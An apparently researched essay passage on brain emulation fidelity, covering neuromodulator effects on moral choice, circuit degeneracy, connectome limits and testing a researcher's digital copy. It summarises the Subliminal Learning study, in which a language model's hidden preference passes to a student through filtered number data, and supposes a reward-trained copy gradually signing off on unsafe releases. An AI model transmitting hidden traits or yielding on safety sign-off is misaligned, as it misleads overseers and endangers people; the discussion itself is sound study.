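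Outside the laboratory, dopamine drugs can have much larger effects. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, which act on some of the same receptors as dopamine. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Among those taking an agonist, 17.1 percent had an impulse-control disorder, such as compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behavior, compared with 6.9 percent of the others. This survey can't prove that the drugs were responsible, because doctors don't choose at random who gets them. But in 2018 Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues published a study that followed patients for several years, and the disorders gradually resolved in those who stopped taking agonists.

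It isn't obvious that these patients' values change. A man who empties his savings at a casino may still rank his family above gambling when he thinks about it calmly. But values, as defined here, include being motivated by one's ranking, and the drug can at least break the connection between ranking and motivation. The drug doesn't necessarily affect moral choices in general. The one Parkinson's study in Capitani and colleagues' review found no overall difference in moral decisions between 19 patients and 20 healthy people.

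### Why a drug effect doesn't place values in molecules

It is tempting to argue from these results that a copy needs to be accurate down to the molecule:

1. Changing the amount of a chemical in someone's brain changes her values.
2. So molecules realize her values.
3. So a copy has to reproduce the molecules.

The second step doesn't follow, because a chemical can make a difference to a value without realizing it. A value is realized by the physical properties that are enough for having it, and many things can affect the value without being among those properties. For example, thin air at high altitude impairs climbers' judgment, but that doesn't show that oxygen molecules realize good judgment.

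Crockett and colleagues describe the volunteers' choices with a short equation that mentions no molecules. Leaving out a term for people's stronger reaction to losses than to gains, it is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where ΔV is how much better the alternative seems than the default, Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is how averse the person is to harm. At κ = 0, she would accept any number of shocks for a little more money. As κ approaches 1, she would give up almost anything to prevent a single shock. She is indifferent when ΔV is zero, so her price per shock is

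Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ)

With money in pounds, a price of 35 pence corresponds to a κ of about 0.26, and 60 pence to about 0.38.

Suppose a circuit model multiplies the harm signal by an adjustable gain g, with g = 1 on placebo. The price per shock is then gκ/(1 − κ). Setting g to 1.7 raises 35 pence to 60 and 44 pence to 75, very close to the 60 and 73 in the table, so changing one number can reproduce the average effect of citalopram on both prices. This fits Crockett and colleagues' interpretation that serotonin affects how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones in general, rather than specifically how they think about others.

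Citalopram also weakened the usual tendency to decide faster when one option was clearly better, and explaining this might require another variable besides this simple gain. The equation with all its terms correctly predicted about 84 percent of choices, so it leaves some of each person's behavior unexplained.

One gain for the whole brain may also be too crude. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) discuss drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1 and show promise against addiction. Hundreds of kinds of neuron have receptors for this hormone. In some parts of the brain the drugs affect the reward of taking a substance, and in others the craving for it or the response to reminders of it. A model might therefore need a separate gain for each kind of cell. That would be much more work, but the model would still be far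 less detailed than one that tracks individual molecules.

The levodopa result also shows that a formula can fit people's choices without explaining them. Crockett and colleagues offer two explanations. Dopamine might make people less uncertain about how much a stranger minds the shock, so they no longer allow a safety margin. Or it might amplify the brain's response to being safe when someone else will receive the shock. Either would appear in the equation as a lower κ for strangers. But if the first explanation is right, telling people exactly how much the stranger minds should shrink the effect. Someone who copied only the value of κ could not predict what would happen in that case.

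### What would show more than a difference

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a stricter test, which he calls mutual manipulability, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. To show that a part belongs to the mechanism for an activity, experimenters should be able to change the activity by intervening on the part, and to change what the part does by getting the whole animal or person to engage in the activity.

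Experiments link neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex to choice in both directions. Stimulating the area changes which juice a monkey chooses, and giving the monkey a choice changes how the neurons fire. The evidence for serotonin is less complete, because the drug experiments tested only the effects of changing serotonin. A 2024 study by Seth Batten and colleagues provides some evidence in the other direction. During brain surgery on a few awake patients with Parkinson's disease, they estimated serotonin and dopamine levels while the patients accepted or rejected offers of money. Serotonin levels varied with the value of the current offer.

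But passing the test isn't enough to show that something in the brain carries values. Oxygen nearly passes too, since depriving the brain of it changes what someone decides, and making a decision changes blood oxygen enough for a scanner to detect. Craver tries to exclude such background conditions on the grounds that interfering with them tends to have broad, unspecific effects. Citalopram's effect was more specific, since the drug changed how people weighed shocks but not their pain thresholds.

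Even if serotonin is part of the mechanism, a copy may need only its concentration, or only its effect on how neurons respond. An experiment could test this by raising serotonin in an animal and then restoring its neurons' normal responses by another method. If the animal's choices also returned to normal, serotonin would have mattered only through those responses, and a model of the responses could leave serotonin out. If the choices stayed different, the model would be missing something. The experiment resembles the lumpability test for small circuits, but with a preference as the outcome.

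### Learning and steering

The discussion so far assumes that a copy needs the same level of detail everywhere, but Byrnes, who made the transistor comparison, thinks different parts of the brain have quite different jobs. His essay *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. Its signals are useless at first and become useful through experience. The steering subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its innate circuits evolved for particular purposes, and some of them send reward signals to the learning subsystem.

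According to Byrnes, those signals explain why people and squirrels each learn behavior that suits their own species, although their cortexes learn in roughly similar ways. He calls the innate sources of reward "drives" and distinguishes them from explicit goals. The goal of getting out of debt, for example, depends on drives but also on a concept of debt, which no innate circuit contains.

The division explains why the brain seems to process sights twice. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird. Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have wired this reaction to neurons in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent a bird. So the brainstem has its own, cruder visual system. The same problem arises for moral values. An innate circuit can respond to a scream, but it can't recognize an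 undocumented equipment fault in a test log. The researcher must have learned something that connects the log to whatever makes her dislike the thought of people getting hurt.

Chen and Macosko argue that recent maps of cell types support this division. Whole-brain atlases of the mouse have identified thousands of cell types based on which genes are active in each cell. Neurons are most varied in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex mostly repeats the same types with small variations. Chen and Macosko infer that evolution expanded the learning subsystem by copying a general-purpose design, and the steering subsystem by adding specialized cells for one task after another. They compare the steering subsystem to a reward function, the rule that defines success for a machine-learning system.

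The atlases are good evidence that evolution built the two sets of regions differently, but weaker evidence about values, because a region could have hundreds of cell types for tasks unrelated to values. Chen and Macosko's example of specialized circuitry is swallowing, which requires precise control of dozens of muscles. Stimulating specialized cells in the deep regions provides more direct evidence. In rodents, it can cause thirst, nausea or something like loneliness. Chen and Macosko also cite case studies of people who felt despair or shame, or became extremely generous, when doctors stimulated these regions.

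If the division is right, a copy needs different kinds of detail in different places. Its makers might manage with a few models of cortical neurons, but they would have to measure an enormous number of connections, which hold what the person has learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons to measure but many more kinds to understand, and many of those neurons also release neuropeptides. Because these circuits are innate, some of their rules could come from studying other people, but the settings would have to come from the person herself. Chen and Macosko point out that drives change in strength with puberty, body fat and social rank.

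### How much of an adult's values are learned

Everyone in this debate agrees that both innate drives and learning matter. Chen and Macosko emphasize the drives, and say that compassion, social bonding and curiosity are innate and belong to the steering subsystem. Byrnes thinks social instincts underlie altruism, guilt and a sense of justice, but adds that an innate drive needn't match any everyday word such as "altruism".

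In their 2022 essay *The shard theory of human values*, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put more weight on learning. They assume the innate reward circuits are fairly simple. When an action leads to reward, the brain becomes more likely to produce it again in similar situations, and over the years these learned tendencies become the person's values. A child might first help a friend because it brings a smile, and later help friends who will never find out. On this account, an adult's values lie mostly in what she has learned, and she may pursue them even when they bring no reward.

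Prefrontal cortex injuries very early in life provide some evidence for the role of learning. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly toward others, as patients with later injuries sometimes do. Patients injured later generally still know the moral rules they learned beforehand, but these two also reasoned immaturely about moral problems, apparently because they had never learned those rules. Two cases are weak evidence, and both sides could explain them, because Byrnes also counts the prefrontal cortex as part of the learning subsystem.

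Byrnes's evidence for social instincts includes high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known personally. They seem to understand the world and other people perfectly well but lack some of the usual concern for others. This shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee concern, but not whether such people were born without a drive or have the drive and learned something different from it. In what may be the opposite condition, the neuroscientist Björn Merker has described some children born with almost no cortex who still smile, laugh, and prefer familiar people and particular pieces of music. Simple likes and dislikes therefore seem to need much less cortex than reasoning does.

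For copying an adult, the important question is whether her learned values would last without the drives that helped form them. Byrnes thinks curiosity might. An AI system may need an innate drive to explore at first, but later it can seek information because it has learned that information is useful. Kindness to strangers is harder to explain that way, because the researcher isn't refusing to sign in order to get something else she wants. If Pope and Turner are right, her concern could last anyway, as a habit of thought that no longer needs rewarding. It's unclear how long it would last, since a brain that keeps learning could also unlearn that habit.

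Evidence from adults suggests that their values still depend to some extent on the steering subsystem. Citalopram, which acts on serotonin, changed how much adults would pay to spare a stranger pain, and the neurons that supply the brain with serotonin are in the brainstem. According to Koenigs and colleagues, the vmPFC connects to brainstem regions that produce the bodily side of emotion. Their patients with vmPFC damage may have kept what they learned about right and wrong but lost some of the connection between a thought and the reaction that used to come with it. Neither finding shows what would happen if the steering subsystem were missing altogether.

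### A cortex without its steering subsystem

Some people who think about brain emulation worry that engineers will produce a rough working copy of the cortex before the rest of the brain. The cortex is more uniform, and it's easier to check whether a copy can solve problems than whether it gets angry at the right times. The main reason to expect an emulation to be trustworthy is that it would contain whatever makes people caring and wise. That reason no longer applies if the engineers leave out the hypothalamus and brainstem or model them badly.

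The researcher's cortex alone might still be able to explain why two missing runs matter, quote the release rules and predict accurately that she would refuse to sign. It could then sign anyway, because knowing what she would do is different from being motivated to do it. The vmPFC patients are only a partial precedent. They knew the rules and still weighed harm unusually, but their damage was to the cortex itself. So even a perfect copy of the steering subsystem wouldn't be enough if the copy got the learned side of her concern wrong.

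A copy of the cortex alone would also need a substitute for the missing signals. In a living person, the brainstem keeps the cortex awake, and Byrnes expects any system that learns as the brain does to need a source of reward. The copy's makers would have to choose that source. Byrnes warns that future AI developers could use drives unlike any in humans, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. If a company rewarded the researcher's copy for releasing products on time, the copy might at first refuse to sign off on a release because of what the researcher had learned, then become slightly more willing each month.

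## Whether the same behavior implies the same mechanism

Some neural circuits behave almost identically even though their mechanisms differ in structure, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. So if a copy of the researcher signed every release she has signed and refused every one she has refused, her colleagues would still have reason to distrust the inference that whatever makes her refuse also makes the copy refuse.

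The inference is much safer if "the same behavior" means giving the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. Two deterministic machines with finitely many states that behave the same in this sense reduce to the same smallest machine once one merges the states whose differences never affect the outputs. But nobody can try every sequence of inputs on a person or her copy. Also, a fever, a drug or the loss of some neurons changes the machine itself, so it isn't an input in this sense.

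### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The best-studied case of degeneracy is in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. A pacemaker group bursts spontaneously and inhibits the other two groups, LP and PY. As the inhibition wears off, LP fires and then PY.

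Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely such a circuit's parts must be set. They simulated a simplified version with one model neuron for each group and seven synapses between them. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths. The weakest setting was no synapse at all, and the strongest almost completely controlled the receiving neuron's voltage. The number of combinations was

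5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

They simulated all of them and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features of the rhythm, such as cycle length and the gaps between bursts.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it |
|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 |
| The three groups burst in the right order | 4,047,375 |
| All 15 features are within the lobsters' normal range | 452,516 |
| All 15 features are also within 10 percent of one chosen circuit's | 207, 534 or 633, depending on the circuit chosen |

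Only 2.2 percent of the circuits produced a normal rhythm, so the settings of the parts do matter. But the successful circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest setting. Even among the few hundred circuits that closely matched a chosen one, most synapses covered their whole range. The seventh synapse, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (on a scale that went up to 100) in only 0.1 percent of the normal circuits. It is also weak in real animals. We can therefore infer something about this synapse from the circuit's behavior, but very little about most of the other parts.

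*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains why we should expect degeneracy. A circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so there must be many different circuits that produce the same output. The same is surely true of people, since a person has hundreds of trillions of synapses and has made far fewer decisions.

A search through models shows only what is possible. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether databases of models are suitable for finding out how real circuits are built. But Prinz and colleagues note some direct evidence. When experimenters measured electrical currents in the same identifiable neuron in different animals, the density of the channels carrying a current varied severalfold.

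Degeneracy also appears in models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar memories distinct. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes four model networks that had similar activity and told similar inputs apart about equally well. Their synaptic strengths varied widely, and in one network a whole class of neurons never fired.

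### Why the parts have to fit one another

Degeneracy suggests that a copy of a brain can work without having every synapse exactly right. But the parts of a working circuit compensate for one another, so whether one part's value is acceptable depends on the values of the others.

As an invented example, suppose a rhythm needs two currents, A and B, that add up to 10 units. One animal has 8 units of A and 2 of B, another has 2 of A and 8 of B, and both have a normal rhythm. If engineers copying the first animal can measure only B, and they fill in A with the average of the two animals, they get 5 + 2 = 7 units. That total is too low, even though each value is reasonable on its own.

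The makers of an emulation would be in this position whenever they couldn't measure something in the researcher's brain and used a typical value from other people instead. A typical person might react strongly to other people's anger but make up for it by waiting a day before answering. A copy that combined that person's strong reaction with the researcher's own habit of answering at once could give in to managers whom both of them would have resisted.

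### What heat reveals

Crabs don't regulate their body temperature, so their circuits have to work in both cold and warm water. Heat makes most ion channels open wider and faster, but it affects some types more than others. A standard description multiplies each current's strength by

Q^((T − 10)/10)

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and Q is the factor by which the current grows for every 10 degrees of warming. Suppose that Q is 1.2 for current A and 2 for current B. At 10 degrees, both animals in the invented example have a total of 10 units. At 25 degrees, the first has 16.2 and the second has 25.3. If the rhythm fails above 20, only the second animal is in trouble, although nobody could have told them apart in cold water.

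Real crabs cope better than this example suggests. *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (Tang, Taylor and colleagues, 2012) reports that the neurons of the pyloric rhythm keep firing at remarkably similar points in the cycle between 7 and 23 degrees. This is despite the paper's point that one would expect animals with different circuits to respond differently to heat. Degenerate mechanisms can therefore keep behaving alike through quite a large disturbance, perhaps because natural selection has removed those that don't.

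The differences begin to show at higher temperatures. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, built models that could fail in two qualitatively different ways, similar to those seen in experiments. How a model failed depended on its exact settings at 11 degrees, and models that behaved very similarly at that temperature diverged greatly when hot. Something similar happens in living crabs. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms in the crab Cancer borealis* reports that when experimenters warmed crabs from 11 to 28 degrees, the heartbeat became irregular at different temperatures in different animals and recovered differently as they cooled. The pyloric rhythm also broke down in the heat.

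Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, studied what happens inside such circuits before they fail. They chose 36 models that all cycled about once per second at 10 degrees. For each model, they found several sets of temperature sensitivities that preserved the pattern up to 25 degrees while the rhythm sped up. The currents behind the pattern changed a great deal. With warming, a potassium current that depends on calcium grew sixfold in one model's pacemaker and shrank a little in another's.

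A model's mechanism could also change as it warmed. For instance, one potassium current might help end each burst in the cold and a different one in the heat, so removing a current could have quite different effects at the two temperatures. A copy that passed this removal test at 10 degrees might have failed it at 25.

For the researcher, the equivalent of heat might be a week without sleep, a threat to her job or a new medicine. A copy could match her through years of ordinary reviews and then behave differently from her under one of these conditions, as in the two-state example where stress changed the mix of hidden states. The crab results show that long agreement under ordinary conditions is compatible with such a divergence, even in a circuit with only a few kinds of neuron, though they don't show that it would happen.

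### What a wiring diagram leaves undetermined

If behavior doesn't identify the mechanism, a map of the neurons' connections might seem to settle the matter. But the map doesn't show how readily each neuron responds. In a common simplified model, the activity r of neuron i settles at

rᵢ = φ(gᵢ(Σ wᵢⱼrⱼ + bᵢ))

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, bᵢ is a constant background input, gᵢ is the neuron's gain, and φ is a curve that limits how active a neuron can get. A connectome supplies estimates of w and leaves g and b unknown for every neuron. They can matter a great deal. If a neuron excites itself through a connection of strength 1, a brief burst of activity dies away when its gain is 0.5 but can sustain itself when its gain is 2. Shiu's team avoided this problem in their fly model by giving every neuron the same properties.

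Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much of what a wiring diagram leaves out can be recovered from recordings. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for a brain, gave a "student" network the teacher's wiring but not its gains or background inputs, and trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons. They then tested whether the student's other neurons also behaved like the teacher's. Two of the teachers used real connectomes, one from the circuit that moves a fly larva and one from the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

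Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the rest well above chance. The number required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the whole network's activity varies. For example, if a thousand neurons only track the fly's heading, two numbers, how far north and how far east it is facing, may come close to describing the activity of them all. Recording a few of these neurons might then be enough, even if there were ten thousand. Students without the connectome couldn't predict the unrecorded neurons.

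This is encouraging for emulation, since nobody can record every neuron in a human brain. But the student in these simulations followed the same kind of equation as its teacher, and only the values of g and b were unknown. If hormones had also affected the teacher's activity, the student would have had no variable for them. The dimensionality of the brain activity behind a person's judgment is also unknown, though it is probably much higher than for a sense of direction. Recordings from calm weeks might miss the dimensions that matter only under pressure.

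Knowing what a circuit is for can sometimes replace recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways and trained its unknown properties so that the network detected motion. The model predicted the activity of real neurons without having been fitted to recordings. This approach works for motion detection because scientists can say what the task is. If engineers trained the unknown properties of the researcher's connectome to "review safety tests well", they might get an excellent reviewer that had her wiring but weighed a stranger's injury differently than she does.

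Recordings of neurons' activity can't replace knowledge of their wiring either. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes models trained to reproduce measured activity in the cortex, some with realistic limits on synaptic strength and some without. Their firing rates matched the data almost equally well (similarity scores of 0.73 with the limits and 0.70 without), but their connections were organized differently. In one group of excitatory neurons, the strongest connections joined cells that preferred the same direction of motion when the limits were in place, but tended to join cells that preferred different orientations when the limits were removed.

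Even in combination, a map may give the most detail about the less important part of a circuit. According to *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, models of the crab's circuit tolerate changes in their synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels, which an ordinary connectome doesn't record. This finding concerns one small rhythmic circuit, and a brain that stores decades of learning in its synapses may well be different.

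### Predicting activity or copying its causes

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* includes a disagreement about what data of this kind could achieve. Thiergart worried about how a network trained to predict neural activity would behave in new situations. With a faithful emulation, Thiergart said, we at least understand the structure and can look at many living humans to see how minds with that structure turn out.

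Davidad mostly agreed with her. He thought neural activity would be slightly better training data than words, because it carries more information about what generates a person's behavior. But the network could still go wrong outside its training data. Copying the brain's physical causes, in his view, is a different kind of thing:

1. A trained network extends its examples to new cases by induction, and many different rules fit the same examples.
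2. Which of these rules it learns depends partly on its own built-in biases.
3. Someone who has measured the physical causes of all the brain's information processing can deduce what the brain will do.
4. So the biases of any trained components no longer affect the prediction.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, anyone who knows the state x and the rule f can calculate the next state, then the one after that, for any inputs. This holds whether or not the Thursday log resembles anything in the researcher's past. This is the best argument for emulation over imitation. It is valid, but the truth of its conclusion depends on two premises that the makers would have to establish by induction.

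One premise of the deduction is that x contains everything that affects what happens next. If x leaves out a hormone that matters, the calculation will still run but give the wrong answer. The deduction therefore holds only if the level being copied is sufficient, and the evidence for that comes from experiments on some neurons under some conditions.

Robin Hanson gives a reason for optimism about this premise. In a passage quoted in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023), he argues that because brains evolved to process signals robustly, the parts that carry signals should be largely isolated from the many other physical processes around them. Artificial ears already work because engineers could separate the signal from everything else.

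Byrnes replies with cases in which the separation is hard to find. If an animal eats something new and feels sick a few hours later, it learns to avoid that food. Electrical signals don't last nearly long enough to link the two events. But new tastes set off molecular changes in the insular cortex that last between three and eight hours, and these seem to explain the learning. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would leave out these changes and might find that the data made no sense. Byrnes argues more generally that people who simulate a process without understanding what it is for can't tell whether they have measured the right things until the simulation reproduces the behavior. Even then, they may not know whether it is accurate enough.

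The other premise is that the rule f is right. Davidad's own plan includes a machine-learning team that would learn how to turn a scan, including its densities of membrane proteins, into equations for the neurons' activity. That is induction too, and the biases of the models the team trains could affect the equations.

Still, induction about small parts has an advantage. When the researcher reviews a release unlike any she has seen, her synapses probably still receive the same kinds of pulses and transmitters as on any other day. Engineers can also test a rule for one kind of synapse on a great many examples, but they have only three or four of her rare refusals to study. The advantage shrinks when the neurons themselves are in unusual conditions, as in a person with a fever or an overheated crab.

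In the comments on the discussion, davidad said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to form memories or learn. His deduction would therefore cover the researcher's reaction on Thursday but not what she thinks of the team a month later.

### Checking whether the causes are the same

Sandberg wanted experiments on what causes a copy's responses. Testers could run them by making the same change in the copy and the original and checking whether both respond the same way. With a worm, they could silence one neuron in the animal and its counterpart in the model. With the researcher, they could start with her reasons. If she refused to sign because two runs were missing, she should sign when the runs are restored and everything else, including her manager's impatience, stays the same. A copy that still refuses was responding to something else, perhaps the manager's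 tone.

This kind of test can distinguish reasons that look the same in a record of past decisions, but it can't distinguish mechanisms below the level at which the testers intervene. Two copies might both respond to the missing runs, one because it pictures an injured stranger and the other because it has learned that missing runs lead to trouble.

In the same discussion, Sandberg said the whole project could fail without anyone noticing, because biological models have so many adjustable settings that engineers could keep tuning a wrong model until it fitted the data very well. He wanted the data to show which explanation was right, as well as which settings fitted best.

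He proposed checking the methods on a system whose explanation is already known, an idea the participants called the "neural pretty printer". Engineers would take an artificial network that performs a known computation, convert it into realistic model neurons, fold these into a three-dimensional piece of simulated tissue and simulate a scan of it. A separate team would then try to recover the computation from the scan. If the team arrived at a different computation with the same outputs, the methods would have failed in the way degeneracy predicts. But Sandberg acknowledged that the test can't reveal a biological process its makers have overlooked, because the simulated tissue contains only what they already know about.

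### What a student network inherits

Artificial networks have the same problem, but it is easier to study in them because researchers can read every connection. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* reports that networks trained on the same task, with the same measure of success, learned to switch between rhythms in different ways. Some changed the strength of their oscillations, and others changed how the oscillations interfered with one another. Which mechanism a network learned depended on its random starting settings.

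Pressure toward simplicity reduces these differences. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that penalizing complicated or numerous connections made networks more alike in their behavior, internal activity and connection strengths. This gives some support to Sandberg's guess that the simplest way to fake something is to be it. But these networks were all of one kind, so they may have converged on the simplest solution for that kind of network, which needn't be the one a brain uses.

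A result about language models suggests that the starting point can matter even more when one network learns from another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence that contained anything else and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward. When the two models started from different base models, the preference mostly failed to transfer.

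Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. In outline, suppose the teacher's settings are the shared starting settings plus a small change Δ. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each setting. One small step of training toward the teacher's outputs changes the student's settings by

δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. How far this moves the student in the teacher's direction is given by

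δ · Δ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher, even if the training examples have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different settings, the difference in outputs is no longer JΔ, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

This result matters for lo-fi uploading, which relies on a person's outputs to carry the structure that produced them. The number sequences carried something invisible, but mainly to a student that already shared the teacher's structure. A transformer trained on the researcher's reports never shared a starting point with her brain. It may learn whatever her reports reveal, but there is little reason to expect it to learn the rest of her character from them.

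Digital twins could even inherit traits from a language model instead of from the researcher. If their makers used a language model to write extra examples in the researcher's style, then trained a twin built on the same base model with those examples, some of the language model's preferences might pass to the twin without appearing in any example.

Applying this to people is an inference. The theorem covers small changes to artificial networks that learn by gradient descent, and nobody has tested anything similar with a brain as the teacher. Starting the student from a general model of the human brain, as Gwern proposes, might bring it closer to the person. But no two people start life with the same synapses, so the theorem wouldn't cover that case either.

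### Which data narrow the range of mechanisms

Additional records of ordinary behavior become less and less helpful, because the mechanisms that fit the earlier records all tend to produce the same routine approvals. Prinz and colleagues searched 20 million candidates for one circuit and found only a few hundred that closely matched its rhythm, but those still differed in most of their synapses.

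Perturbations can separate candidates that ordinary behavior can't. In the invented crab example, an observer in cold water knows only that A + B = 10, which fits endless combinations. If she also knows how strongly heat affects each current, a measurement at 25 degrees gives her

1.31A + 2.83B = 16.2

Only A = 8 and B = 2 satisfy both equations. Prinz and colleagues similarly suggested that requiring their circuits to work under various neuromodulators could rule out more of them.

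A person's life includes natural experiments of this kind. The researcher has reviewed logs while ill, after a bereavement and in the first weeks of a new medicine, and a dozen decisions from those times might be better evidence of how she works than a hundred from ordinary weeks. Someone could test an emulation that represents sleep or serotonin under simulated versions of the same conditions. With an imitator, they could only tell it that it was tired, and its response would reflect how tired people are described in the text it was trained on.

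Recordings and wiring are most informative together, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that data on both from the same individual are exceptionally rare. No method yet records every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passively recording activity is often not enough to determine a model's settings, and that researchers need to stimulate or silence chosen neurons and see what changes. Researchers can do this freely in a worm or a fly, but only to a very limited extent in a person.

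Mapping a brain's synapses destroys the brain, so any recordings and perturbations must be done while the person is alive. If the emulation's makers later find that two different mechanisms fit all their measurements, they can't go back and run the experiment that would show which one the person's brain used.

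## How much fidelity trust requires

The researcher's colleagues may never have proof that a copy of her works by the same mechanism she does. They need to decide how closely a copy must match her, and in which respects, before they can trust it, and then find a way to test whether a copy meets that standard.

### The roadmap's success criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom describe success in brain emulation in stages. The first stages produce a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. A "functional brain emulation" must then produce basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation must show the full human range of behavior and learning, but it needn't resemble any particular person.

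An "individual brain emulation" must resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other. A "social role-fit emulation" must be able to fill a role, such as the researcher's job, and other people must accept it in that role. The most demanding version must pass a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the researcher can't tell her answers from the copy's. Sandberg and Bostrom call the highest criteria poorly understood and hard to turn into tests, and their roadmap mainly covers the stages up to the individual brain.

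The individual standard doesn't define how close the copy has to be. A copy that agreed with the researcher on 97 of every 100 releases might resemble her more than anyone else does, yet disagree with her on every release like Thursday's. The standard also covers brain activity in general, much of which supports vision, movement and balance. A copy could match all of that activity and still give less weight to a stranger's injury than she does.

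The personalized Turing test is harder to pass, but it is limited by what the judges know. A person's friends know how she talks and what annoys her, but not what she would do in a crisis that has never happened, so they couldn't recognize a wrong answer about one.

The copy also loses nothing by telling a judge that it wouldn't sign. Park and colleagues' digital twins predicted people's attitudes much better than they predicted how people would divide real money. Studies of digital twins score a copy against the person's own consistency, but that would be hard to do for the researcher's refusals because she has faced each of those cases only once.

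### Batteries of tests

Linssen and Koene propose using a large battery of tests to define an emulation's fidelity as how closely its results match the original person's. The emulation should match her poor results as well as her good ones, so if she has dyslexia, it should have it too.

Some of the tests compare how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, how closely neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can reveal errors that might not show up in conversation. For example, if a simulation's time steps are too large, its neurons can fire in artificial synchrony, which gradually disappears as the steps get smaller.

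Other tests cover behavior, including planning, memory, attention, language and understanding other people. Linssen and Koene would add aptitude tests in the person's own field and questions about personal memories. The researcher's aptitude test might use a stack of test logs, a few with missing runs.

No standard battery of tests for judging fidelity exists yet. Linssen and Koene say it isn't clear which tests are necessary or what scores would be good enough, and scientists can't generally decode what spikes mean. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion." But the researcher's colleagues may not need every test, since an emulation of her with clumsy hands could still review logs exactly as she does.

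Zanichelli and colleagues say the field lacks standard criteria, and they want tests to include how a model responds to controlled disturbances. Their scale for rating a model's behavior ranks handling situations unlike those used to build it above complete success in familiar ones. It also ranks learning over years, which an afternoon of tests cannot measure, above learning over days.

It is also unclear what should count as a match, because two runs of a chaotic system soon diverge. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to predicting weather and climate. Over short periods, testers can check whether a simulated animal does what the real one did next. Over longer periods, they can only check its "behavioral climate", meaning whether it behaves in the ways real animals do and about as often. This is a sensible standard for ordinary behavior,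 but a climate model can get the average rainfall right and the frequency of severe floods wrong. Similarly, a simulation could match the researcher's ordinary behavior but not the rare decisions that matter most to the researcher's colleagues.

Linssen and Koene also warn that uploading itself could change someone's personality, needs, desires and goals. A person who no longer has a body might come to want different things even if the engineers made no mistakes. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first battery of tests right after the upload, so the results mainly reflect the new medium rather than later changes in how the person sees herself.

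Giving the original person and the copy the same battery of tests is a good way to find copying errors, but the person's colleagues will rely on the copy months later. A change in its goals would matter to them whether it came from a bad scan or from reflection. They could repeat the battery every few months, but they would no longer have the original to compare the results with. If the copy had become more lenient, they couldn't tell whether the original would have too.

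A test result also applies only to the version tested. Linssen and Koene point out that an operator could replace all the neurons of one type in a running emulation with a more or less detailed variant. They expect companies to compete on cost, which would give operators a reason to choose the cheaper variant.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose testers give the copy 3,000 logs and it makes no wrong decisions. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

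(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

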